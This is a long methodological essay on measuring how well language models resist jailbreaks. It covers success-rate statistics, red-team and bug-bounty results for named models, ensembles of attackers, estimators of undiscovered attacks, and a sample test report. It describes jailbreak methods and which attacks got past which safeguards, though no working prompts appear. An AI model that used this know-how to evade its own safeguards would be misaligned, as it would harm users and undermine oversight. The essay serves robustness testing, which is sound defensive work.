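This 8.5% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, whereas the 8.5% in the cyber jailbreak test is a share of single requests. If all 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt would be

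1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) = 0.59%.

Under the same assumptions, an attack with an 8.5% chance of success per attempt would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The two tests involve different threats and safeguards, so the calculation doesn't show that Astra resists injections better than jailbreaks.

Testers often estimate success within k attempts from a larger pool of results. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts on one request and one succeeds. A random selection of 10 attempts includes the success half the time, so the estimated chance of success within 10 is 50%. Within 15, it is 75%. For n attempts with c successes, the general formula is

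1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The tester then averages the result over all requests. This wastes less information than running one batch of k attempts and recording only whether it contained a success.

The formula doesn't account for the order of attempts, which is fine for repeated prompts but wrong for an attacker that learns. If the 20th attempt succeeded only because it built on the first 19, the attacker had no chance of succeeding within 10, but the formula gives 50%. For adaptive attackers, the tester has to keep the attempts in order or restart the whole attack several times.

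An average over scenarios also doesn't show whether every scenario carries some risk or only a few fail every time. In the second case, the developer knows which scenarios to fix.

For its multi-turn jailbreak test, OpenAI reports the chance that none of n attempts gets unsafe help from the model. It does not state how it divides the attempts among the attackers. Ten attempts by one attacker could give quite different results from two attempts by each of five attackers.

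### Old jailbreaks failed and new ones worked

In its automated red-teaming of Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks that had worked on earlier systems, tried systematic variations of established attacks, and searched for new methods. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark for attacking software. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

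If OpenAI had run only the first two parts, it would have had no successful cyber attacks to report. The standard of success differed slightly across the three parts, since help with an exploit is less than a working exploit. Still, the difference in results is what we would expect if the safeguards had improved most against attacks the company already knew.

The attackers could also often read the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which gave them an advantage over outsiders. Ordinary users might not be able to find the same jailbreaks, and an attack that fails even with this extra access is more reassuring than one that fails with normal access.

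OpenAI estimates that one part of this work used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about eight days on 1,000 chips. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many forbidden requests. Astra did not necessarily have less testing, because its estimate covers only part of the search and leaves out the attackers' own computation. OpenAI also says newer attackers such as GPT-Red achieve more with the same computing power.

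Human experts were still needed despite a very large automated search. According to a summary of the GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a vendor, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long hacking tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

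By contrast, the random search behind the AI Security Leaderboard found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different definitions and probably different versions of the safeguards, so their results don't contradict each other. But a buyer who saw only the leaderboard could easily have underestimated what expert attackers can do.

### A filter that blocks one known jailbreak

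Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from general use after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, then restored it in July with a new filter. The filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the problem it targeted. However, the figure covers only one attacker and doesn't measure how well the filter stops other techniques. A modified version of the same technique might also succeed more often, and even a 1% failure rate could be enough for someone who tries many times.

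*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader test of Fable 5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The paper appeared in mid-June, before Fable 5 returned with the new filter. Running the same four families again would show whether the filter helps against attacks other than the one that prompted it.

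### Red teams and bug bounties

Four private organizations also attacked Astra for OpenAI. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI first checked whether the jailbreaks they found got help that its policies forbid, then whether the jailbroken model could still do the work well. For hacking, it used a small part of ExploitBench for the first screening and the full benchmark to measure any loss of ability.

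None of the four found a jailbreak that met these criteria. Some attacks may still have partly succeeded, because an attack that got only a little forbidden information, or made the model much less capable, might not have met them.

Four failures are also weak evidence about a fifth team. If each team had an even chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak, all four would fail

0.5^4 = 6.25%

of the time. The result therefore makes an even chance unlikely but doesn't clearly rule it out. Knowing the hours each team spent would help, but OpenAI does not state them.

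In a bug bounty, the developer opens the search to more people by offering a prize for any jailbreak that meets a set standard. A single valid entry shows that the target can be broken, so the result pools participants much as union coverage pools attackers. When nobody wins, how strongly the result suggests that the target resists jailbreaks depends on who took part and how hard they tried.

The size of the prize affects how hard experts try to jailbreak a model. For example, an expert who expects a 10% chance of winning $20,000 after 100 hours of work has an expected pay of $20 an hour, and many experts could earn more elsewhere. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1%, the expected pay falls to $2 an hour and fewer experts will try. A better-protected model may therefore be tested less thoroughly unless the developer raises the prize. Anthropic's earlier bounty ended without a universal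 jailbreak, but outside experts later found some.

Developers and attackers may disagree about whether a jailbreak counts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said the result wasn't a real jailbreak. An outsider would struggle to settle such a dispute without a published standard for what counts.

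Anthropic later released an early draft of a severity framework, developed with industry partners. SecurityBrief UK reports that its scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is. The scale would distinguish a jailbreak that produces one forbidden paragraph from one that gives the attacker a capable hacking assistant, whereas a plain success rate counts them equally.

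Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology. A tester could therefore measure a jailbreak's capability gain by comparing a jailbroken Fable with Mythos on the same hacking tasks. If Mythos completed 60% of them, Fable 5% and a jailbroken Fable 50%, the jailbreak would have recovered 45 of the 55 percentage points that the safeguards removed.

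### Time to a universal jailbreak

AISI's main measure is how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads its red team, describes this as a recipe that consistently gets harmful, accurate information from the model in tasks that take many exchanges, so a single shocking reply doesn't count. The experts may use any methods they like, so the measure covers whatever attacks they choose without listing them.

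*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that, for two models released about six months apart, the time needed to jailbreak them rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. This 42-fold increase is consistent with the 40-fold difference in expert effort that UK AISI reports. Davies's team broke every system it tested, so a success rate would have hidden the improvement by showing 100% for both models.

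The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the topic. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that advertises only the 5 hours would mislead people about the model's resistance on other topics. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Davies attributes the gains to work on safeguards.

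A single search time is also partly luck. Suppose the experts have a constant chance of success in every hour, and two models are equally hard to break. The chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is then

1 / (1 + r).

Equally hard models would produce a gap of 40-fold or more in the same direction with probability 1/41, or 2.4%, so chance is a poor explanation for AISI's result. Small differences, however, could easily be due to chance. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in a more recent test, AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. If another model took seven hours, that difference would be too small to rank the two, because equally hard models would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 46% of the time.

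Jailbreak times from different years are also hard to compare because the experts improve as they learn from earlier jailbreaks and build better tools. For another system, AISI's team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts. If a new model is twice as hard to break and the team has become twice as fast, the measured time stays the same. Retesting an old model with the new tools would separate the two effects, as long as the team hadn't already learned that model's weaknesses.

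The time AISI took, like the cost estimates in dollars, is only an upper limit on what the fastest attacker would need. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

### Testing each layer of protection

A test of the complete system can miss the failure of one layer. SecureBio, an organization that assesses biological risks, found such a failure in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. In a test about evading biological screening, an early version with the separate filters off rarely refused requests, but every version with full safeguards refused them.

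A missing layer of defense matters most when an attacker gets around the others. If the model and its filters each independently stopped 90% of attacks, 1% would get past both, but 10% would get through if the model stopped none. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the filters.

SecureBio got access on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report a week after that. It could check that the fix worked on its own test, but a week is short for an open-ended search.

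Results for GPT-6 Astra didn't carry over to its successor in other areas either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI said it had observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and had adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

Making a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. In SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. On a jailbreak test alone, the stricter system would look like a pure improvement, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

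### What developers withhold

The strongest argument for secrecy is that a published jailbreak helps attackers immediately, while a fix takes time. AISI got a system to give instructions for making a lethal mixture at home, and the New York Times agreed not to name the system for safety reasons. OpenAI asks its private red teams for full records of their attacks so that it can reproduce the attacks and fix the weaknesses. Publishing those records before the fix would put users at risk, and publishing details of internal policies could make new jailbreaks easier to find.

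Secrecy also helps keep a test useful, because other developers can't train on the prompts. OpenAI does not say whether this is one of its reasons for withholding the Astra prompts.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the results. GPT-5.2's test at least drew on a published academic method. The newer prompts are probably much stronger, but nobody outside the company can tell how varied they are, look for the judge's mistakes or run the prompts on a competitor's model. OpenAI also warns that changes in its policies, graders and datasets generally make older safety scores unsuitable for direct comparison, so readers can't reliably track its progress from card to card.

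*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of cards and safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that an outsider should be able to trace a safety claim back to a measured behavior and forward to the remaining risk. Otherwise, the reader gets the company's judgment with only part of the evidence.

When a company publishes no results, it's hard for outsiders to know whether it ran a test. In 2025, Fortune quoted a governance expert who criticized Google for leaving red-teaming details out of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. The expert suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until the model was available to all users.

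Much of the missing information would be of little use to an attacker. Without revealing any prompts, OpenAI could state how many hours its private red teams worked, who judged the replies and how often the judge was wrong. It could also label its attackers A, B and C, number the requests and publish which attackers succeeded on each request. Readers could then calculate the best single rate and union coverage, though they would still have to trust the company's choice of attackers and its record of the results.

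## Choosing, combining and reporting attackers

Testers have overestimated how well passwords, image classifiers and language models resist attack because they ran only one attacker, or ran a good one badly. Running several well-tuned attackers helps in all three cases but works best for passwords.

| | Passwords | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a tester recognizes success | The guess matches the password | The label is wrong and the change is within the cap | A fallible judge decides |
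| Attempts a tester can afford per item | Up to trillions | Thousands | Usually one to a few hundred |
| Can repeating an attempt change the result? | No | Only if the classifier uses randomness | Yes |
| What happens once an attack is known | An existing password stays the same | Builders tune new defences against it | Developers train against it or filter it |

Jailbreak attackers need tuning just as password-cracking programs do. The cracking programs could do most of what they were capable of only when their default settings were changed, and two thirds of the bijection learning settings never worked on two of the three models. Attackers with similar success rates can also succeed on different requests, just as password guessers with similar success rates can crack different passwords.

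The argument about sharing a budget also applies here, but sharing is more expensive. Someone who divides money equally between four methods spends at most four times what the best method alone would have needed. The extra spending is small when guesses are almost free, but large when each attempt is a conversation that takes an expert half an hour.

Of the ideas from password guessing, the idea that automated methods can stand in for experts applies least well to jailbreaks. All password guessers search the same strings of characters in different orders, and brute force will eventually find any short password. Nobody can list all possible jailbreaks, so an expert may invent one that no program in the ensemble would try.

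### Deriving attackers from the threat model

The choice of attackers depends on the threat model. Published templates and repeated plain requests matter most if the threat is a curious customer with an hour. If it is a skilled group with months, the ensemble needs people and attackers that adapt to the target. A test of an open-weight model should also include gradient attackers.

A grid of attack types can show which types a set of attackers leaves out. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models by technique and by what the attacker is trying to undermine, which gives 24 combinations. It places HarmBench and two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, on this grid. The three had no combination in common and together covered six of the 24. HarmBench's 18 attackers used four techniques, but all tried to get past safety training.

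That narrow focus is fine for a jailbreak test, which doesn't have to cover prompt injection. A filled cell in the grid is weak evidence of good coverage, because it may contain only a poor attacker. The grid helps testers find types of attack they forgot, but only a trial run shows which attackers are strong.

### Adding attackers one at a time

A tester with many candidate attackers can tune them, run them on a trial set of requests and choose greedily. The tester first picks the attacker that succeeds on the most requests, then repeatedly adds the one that succeeds on the most requests that the chosen attackers have missed.

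In the earlier ten-request example, attacker A succeeded on requests 1 to 4, B on 3 to 6 and C on 7. After choosing A, the tester would add B for requests 5 and 6, then C for request 7. If the attackers' costs differ, the tester divides each one's new successes by its cost. Suppose A costs $2 per request, B $10 and C $50. On ten requests, A succeeds four times for $20, B adds two successes for $100, and C adds one for $500.

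Greedy selection doesn't always find the best combination. Suppose a tester can run only two of three attackers. Attacker A succeeds on requests 1 to 5, B on requests 6 to 10, and C on requests 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. Greedy selection picks C first because it has the most successes. Adding either A or B then brings the total to eight requests, but A and B together would have covered all ten.

There is a limit to how badly the greedy choice can do. Suppose all attackers cost the same, and the best possible set of k attackers covers M requests. At any step, the attackers in that best set could together make up the whole shortfall from M. At least one of them must therefore be able to make up 1/k of it, and the greedy choice adds at least as many requests. Each step leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the previous shortfall, so after k steps the coverage is at least

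[1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × M.

This is 75% of the best possible coverage for two attackers and 67% for five. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never below it.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, proved a version of this guarantee for image attacks that need different amounts of computation. Their program chooses an attack and the number of steps to run it, based on the gain per step. They built two ensembles on adversarially trained classifiers and ran them, without further tuning, on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The new ensembles matched or beat existing ones on all but one defence, and in 29 cases found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had reported.

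When attackers differ in cost, the guarantee for greedy selection holds only for budgets that the greedy list uses up exactly. With a fixed budget of $100, for example, greedy selection might start with a $1 attacker that breaks two requests instead of a $100 attacker that breaks 90, because the first breaks more requests per dollar. The remaining $99 would then be too little to buy the better attacker. A simple precaution is to compare the finished ensemble with the best single attacker the whole budget could buy.

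A tester with a small pool of attackers may not need greedy selection. There are 142,506 ways to choose five attackers from thirty, and a computer can check them all quickly once the trial results exist. Greedy selection is more useful when each attacker has many settings and budgets.

Neither method can make up for a poor pool of attackers. If the best five in the pool cover 20% of requests, the guaranteed minimum is 13%, even if an attacker outside the pool would have covered 90%.

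### Why choosing and measuring need separate requests

Choosing the best performers also selects for luck. Suppose 20 attackers each have a 30% chance of success on any request, and a tester tries them all on 50 requests. The highest measured rate will typically be about 42%, but on new requests the same attacker will average 30%. Luck can inflate an ensemble's measured rate in the same way if the tester picks attackers whose chance successes fell on different requests.

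The successes are still real, so a developer who only wants a list of weaknesses to fix can use every result, including those from the trial set. The selection is a problem when someone uses the figure to predict coverage of other requests, or compares it with a control that had no such selection.

With 300 requests, a tester might use 100 to tune and choose attackers and the other 200 for the final measurement. Reworded versions of the same request should go into the same part, because otherwise some requests in the final set won't be new.

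Testers comparing two language models should tune and choose attackers separately for each one, with the same effort. An ensemble chosen on one model will tend to make that model look weaker, much as prompts aimed at earlier GPT models may have favored Astra. Scionis and colleagues built their image ensembles on one group of classifiers and used them on another with little loss, but success carries over less reliably between language models.

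### Matching the rule to the question

The best way to combine results depends on what the reader wants to know. The table below uses the same ten requests and invented costs ($2 for A, $10 for B and $50 for C) and adds a second target. A request's lowest cost is the cost of the cheapest attacker that succeeded on it, similar to the minimum guess number for a password.

| Request | Target 1: successful attackers | Lowest cost | Target 2: successful attackers | Lowest cost |
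|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $2 | A, C | $2 |
| 2 | A | $2 | A, B, C | $2 |
| 3 | A, B | $2 | B, C | $10 |
| 4 | A, B | $2 | C | $50 |
| 5 | B | $10 | C | $50 |
| 6 | B | $10 | C | $50 |
| 7 | C | $50 | C | $50 |
| 8 | None | – | C | $50 |
| 9 | None | – | C | $50 |
| 10 | None | – | None | – |

Union coverage answers whether any tested attacker succeeded. It is 70% for target 1 and 90% for target 2, so target 1 looks safer.

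The lowest cost measures how much effort an attack takes. If unbroken requests count as more expensive than any others, the median lowest cost is $10 for target 1 and $50 for target 2, so target 2 looks safer.

A weighted mean answers how often a stated mix of attackers would succeed. Suppose a developer expects 50% of attackers to use A, 30% to use B and 20% to use C. The weighted means are

target 1: 0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

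target 2: 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%,

so the two targets look equally safe.

A developer worried about casual misuse should probably prefer target 2, because an attacker who can spend at most $10 would succeed on 30% of requests against it, compared with 60% against target 1. A developer worried about well-funded attackers should prefer target 1. A plot of coverage against budget shows both comparisons and the budget at which the order changes.

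The weighted mean is the most fragile of the three because attackers can change their methods. If everyone learned that C works well on target 2, the success rate on that target would rise from 34% to 90%. The mean is reasonable for forecasting ordinary misuse from recent records, but it predicts poorly what a determined adversary will do.

The lowest cost, like the minimum guess number, leaves out failed attempts with other methods. An attacker who tries the methods from cheapest to most expensive would spend $2 + $10 + $50 = $62 on a request where only C succeeds. A report should therefore also give coverage with the cost of failed attempts included.

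The average cost per request also depends on how many requests the attacker wants answered. If an attacker program costs $5,000 to train plus 10 cents per request, the average is about $500 for ten requests but 60 cents for 10,000. Stating the fixed cost separately lets readers calculate the average for their own case.

Coverage at one large budget can hide differences that matter at smaller ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes two models that refused 68.7% and 96.3% of the time but had the same 22.0% coverage after 100 attempts. The tie came from an early round and disappeared after a correction to the prompt encoding, but a large budget can still hide differences. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time, so requests that are moderately easy to break look almost the same as those that are very easy. In the uncorrected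 round, ten attempts were enough to separate all four models.

### Leaving out one attacker at a time

A tester can see how much an ensemble depends on each attacker by removing it and recalculating union coverage. On target 1, coverage falls from 70% to 50% without A, 50% without B and 60% without C. On target 2, removing A or B doesn't change coverage, but removing C lowers it from 90% to 30%. A tester who didn't know about C would have reported that target 2 was much safer than it is.

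The same exercise on published results suggests how large such errors can be. Without Mousetrap, the guaranteed minimum for union coverage on GPT-OSS-120B would have been 51.1% instead of 82%.

Removing attackers one at a time can understate the importance of those that work alike. On GPT-5.1, for example, removing either version of JailCon would leave coverage at 90% or more because the other version would remain. This could wrongly suggest that the ensemble didn't need JailCon. It is better to also test removing all versions of a method together.

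Removing attackers by date is even more informative. If the tester leaves out every attacker published in the past year, the fall in coverage shows how much a year of new ideas added. Next year's ideas may add more or less, but this estimate is more realistic than assuming they will add nothing.

The losses also give a rough forecast of how much a fourth attacker would add. Removing an attacker loses exactly those requests on which it alone succeeded. On target 1, there were five such requests among three attackers, so the average loss was 5/3 requests, or about 17 percentage points. If the attackers were random picks from a large population, a fourth would on average add no more than that.

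### Estimating what no attacker found

Ecologists have a more refined version of this forecast. In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species another trip would find. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes this from the harder question of how many species exist in total. Both methods rely on the rare species in the sample. A collector who has caught many species only once has probably narrowly missed many others.

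In a jailbreak test, each request can be a species and each attacker a trip. Let f₁ be the number of requests on which exactly one attacker succeeded, f₂ the number on which exactly two did, and so on. If r is the number of extra attackers divided by the number already used, the Good–Toulmin estimate of newly broken requests is

r × f₁ − r² × f₂ + r³ × f₃ − …

Target 1 has five requests broken by one attacker and two broken by two. For one extra attacker, r is 1/3 and the estimate is

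5/3 − 2/9 = 1.4 requests.

For target 2, the same formula predicts 1.8 new requests, although only one is left. The prediction is too high because C broke six requests that the others missed, and the formula counts those as evidence that many more remain. An estimate from so few attackers would be very rough anyway, but even larger ensembles have a more serious problem, because nobody chooses attackers at random.

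Testers choose attackers because they work or because they differ from the rest. Choosing attackers that differ produces more requests on which only one attacker succeeds, so the formula overestimates how many new requests further attackers would succeed on. Using many similar attackers can make it underestimate that number. If ten versions of one method all succeed on the same 20 requests, the formula predicts almost no new successes, even though a different method might succeed on many other requests.

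Eriksson describes an extreme case where all the animals live in one cave. An expedition finds either all of them or none, so past catches are no use for predicting the next one. Discovering a new jailbreak technique can be like finding that cave, because the technique may break many requests at once. For example, IHO broke more requests on the Circuit Breakers defence than seven existing attackers could have broken between them.

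Treating each attempt as an independent draw doesn't solve this. Eriksson argues that butterflies caught on the same day tend to resemble each other, so independence is more plausible between days than between butterflies. Attempts by one attacker also tend to resemble each other, and an adaptive attacker's later attempts depend on its earlier ones.

Software testers have faced the same difficulty with fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated program behaviors as species and ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate even though the fuzzer adapted to what it found. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that adaptation makes a given error more likely to be found as the search continues, so early samples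 predict later results poorly.

*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, such estimators tended to underestimate how much of a program a fuzzer could reach. A suspected cause is that fuzzers adapt to coverage feedback, and the team plans to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without it. Jailbreak attackers that learn from refusals could cause a similar underestimate.

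Another method, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between two lists. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the Chapman formula, which researchers have also used to estimate how many faults remain after a software inspection:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of items on both. On target 1, A and B each succeeded on four requests and shared two, which gives 5 × 5 / 3 − 1 = 7.3 breakable requests. Together they had found six.

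The formula assumes that the two lists are independent. If both attackers succeed mainly on easy requests, their successes overlap more than chance would predict and the estimate is too low. If they exploit different weaknesses, the estimate can be far too high. For example, if two attackers each break a different five of the same ten requests, the formula gives 6 × 6 / 1 − 1 = 35 breakable requests, more than the ten that were tested.

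Most errors are harder to spot than that. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, in an experiment where the true number was known. With two kinds of log, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With only the two logs that tended to fail together, the range contained it in 10. In a simulation where some kinds of action were more likely to go unrecorded, the range contained the true number only 18.7% of the time but was hardly any wider, so the problem could not be detected from the output.

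These estimators are therefore most useful for narrow questions, such as whether another thousand random variations of the same prompts are worth running. They can't put a limit on what a new kind of attacker would find.

### A range for union coverage

Even with a fixed set of attackers, union coverage depends partly on which requests happened to be in the test. A tester can estimate this uncertainty by resampling, a method that statisticians call the bootstrap:

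1. Record for each request whether at least one attacker succeeded.
2. Draw the same number of requests at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate union coverage for the draw.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The range for target 1 is wide, about 40% to 100%, because it is based on only ten requests. With 200 requests and the same 70% coverage, it would be about 64% to 76%.

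A tester who resamples results to estimate uncertainty must keep all the attempts on a request together. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in language models, resamples whole prompts because several replies to one prompt are not independent. Treating 200 requests with 80 attempts each as 16,000 independent results would make the uncertainty range far too narrow.

When comparing two targets, the tester should repeatedly draw the same requests for both and calculate the difference each time. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) used this method, paired resampling, to compare AI agents with long and short histories. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacks succeeded 11.4 percentage points more often after a long history, with a range of 7.8 to 15.6. On Claude Sonnet 5, no attack succeeded with either history, so every draw gave a difference of zero. The paper reported this result but did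 not treat it as an informative range.

*Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, likewise warns that a range with no width isn't evidence of certainty, and uses the Wilson interval for simple success rates. If there are no successes on n requests, the interval's upper end is

3.84 / (n + 3.84),

or 7.1% for 50 requests and 1.9% for 200.

Resampling the attackers as well as the requests can't account for attackers missing from the ensemble. With three attackers, only 22% of the draws would include all three, and none could have higher coverage than the original ensemble. Resampling requests doesn't account for missing attackers either, nor for judging errors or variation between runs of the same attacker. The tester has to check these separately.

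### A sample report

The example below is invented, but a report of this length would answer most of the questions that the published results leave open.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Model M, version 3, with its usual filters |
| Threat model | A paying customer without access to the parameters wants usable help with fraud or hacking, may hold conversations and can spend $20 per request |
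| Requests | 200 for measurement; 100 others for tuning and choosing attackers |
| Attackers | A rewrites prompts after refusals; B holds conversations of up to eight turns; C sends fixed templates and encodings; D adapts to this model's filters; full settings in an appendix |
| Budget | Up to $5 and 20 attempts per attacker on each request; D also took 60 hours to design |
| Success rates | A 18%, B 27%, C 6%, D 31% |
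| Controls | Plain request, 80 attempts: 4%; D alone, $20 and 80 attempts: 39% |
| Overlap | One attacker succeeded on 48 requests, two on 32, three on 12, all four on 4 |
| Union coverage | 48%, with a 95% range of 41% to 55% |
| Union coverage by total budget, split equally | $1: 9%; $5: 26%; $10: 38%; $20: 48% |
| Coverage lost without each attacker | A 3 points, B 8, C 0.5, D 12.5 |
| Judge | A model flagged successes on 118 requests; people confirmed 96 using a written definition, then read every reply to 30 of the other 104 requests and found one missed success |
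| Date | Tests ran from November 2 to 13, 2026; newest published attacker from September 2026 |

The union is 17 points above D's own rate. Giving D the whole $20 raises its rate by eight points, so the other nine come from using different attackers. Without D, the tester would have reported 35.5%, which suggests that designing an attacker for these filters was worth the time.

The budget row also gives the lowest costs. At a total of $5, each attacker has spent $1.25, so 26% of requests have a lowest cost of $1.25 or less. The median lowest cost is above $5 because fewer than half the requests were broken.

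Without human review, union coverage would have been 59%. The missed success suggests a smaller error in the other direction. If the same share of all 104 unbroken requests had missed successes, three or four more requests would count as broken, and coverage would be about 50%. To calculate the overlap, reviewers had to check each attacker's successes separately, which takes more work than confirming one success per request.

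The Good–Toulmin formula predicts that a fifth attacker of a similar kind would add about five points. The report leaves this estimate out of the table because attacker D, which contributed most, was designed for this target rather than picked at random.

The tester should keep the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their analysis because existing records weren't detailed enough, and they warn that many faulty comparisons can't be corrected without detailed records.

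A published table of which attackers succeeded on which requests would also let another tester add a fifth attacker later without rerunning the first four, but only while the same version of the target is available. If the developer has changed the model or its filters, the tester should rerun at least some of the old attackers to separate what the new attacker adds from what has changed in the target.
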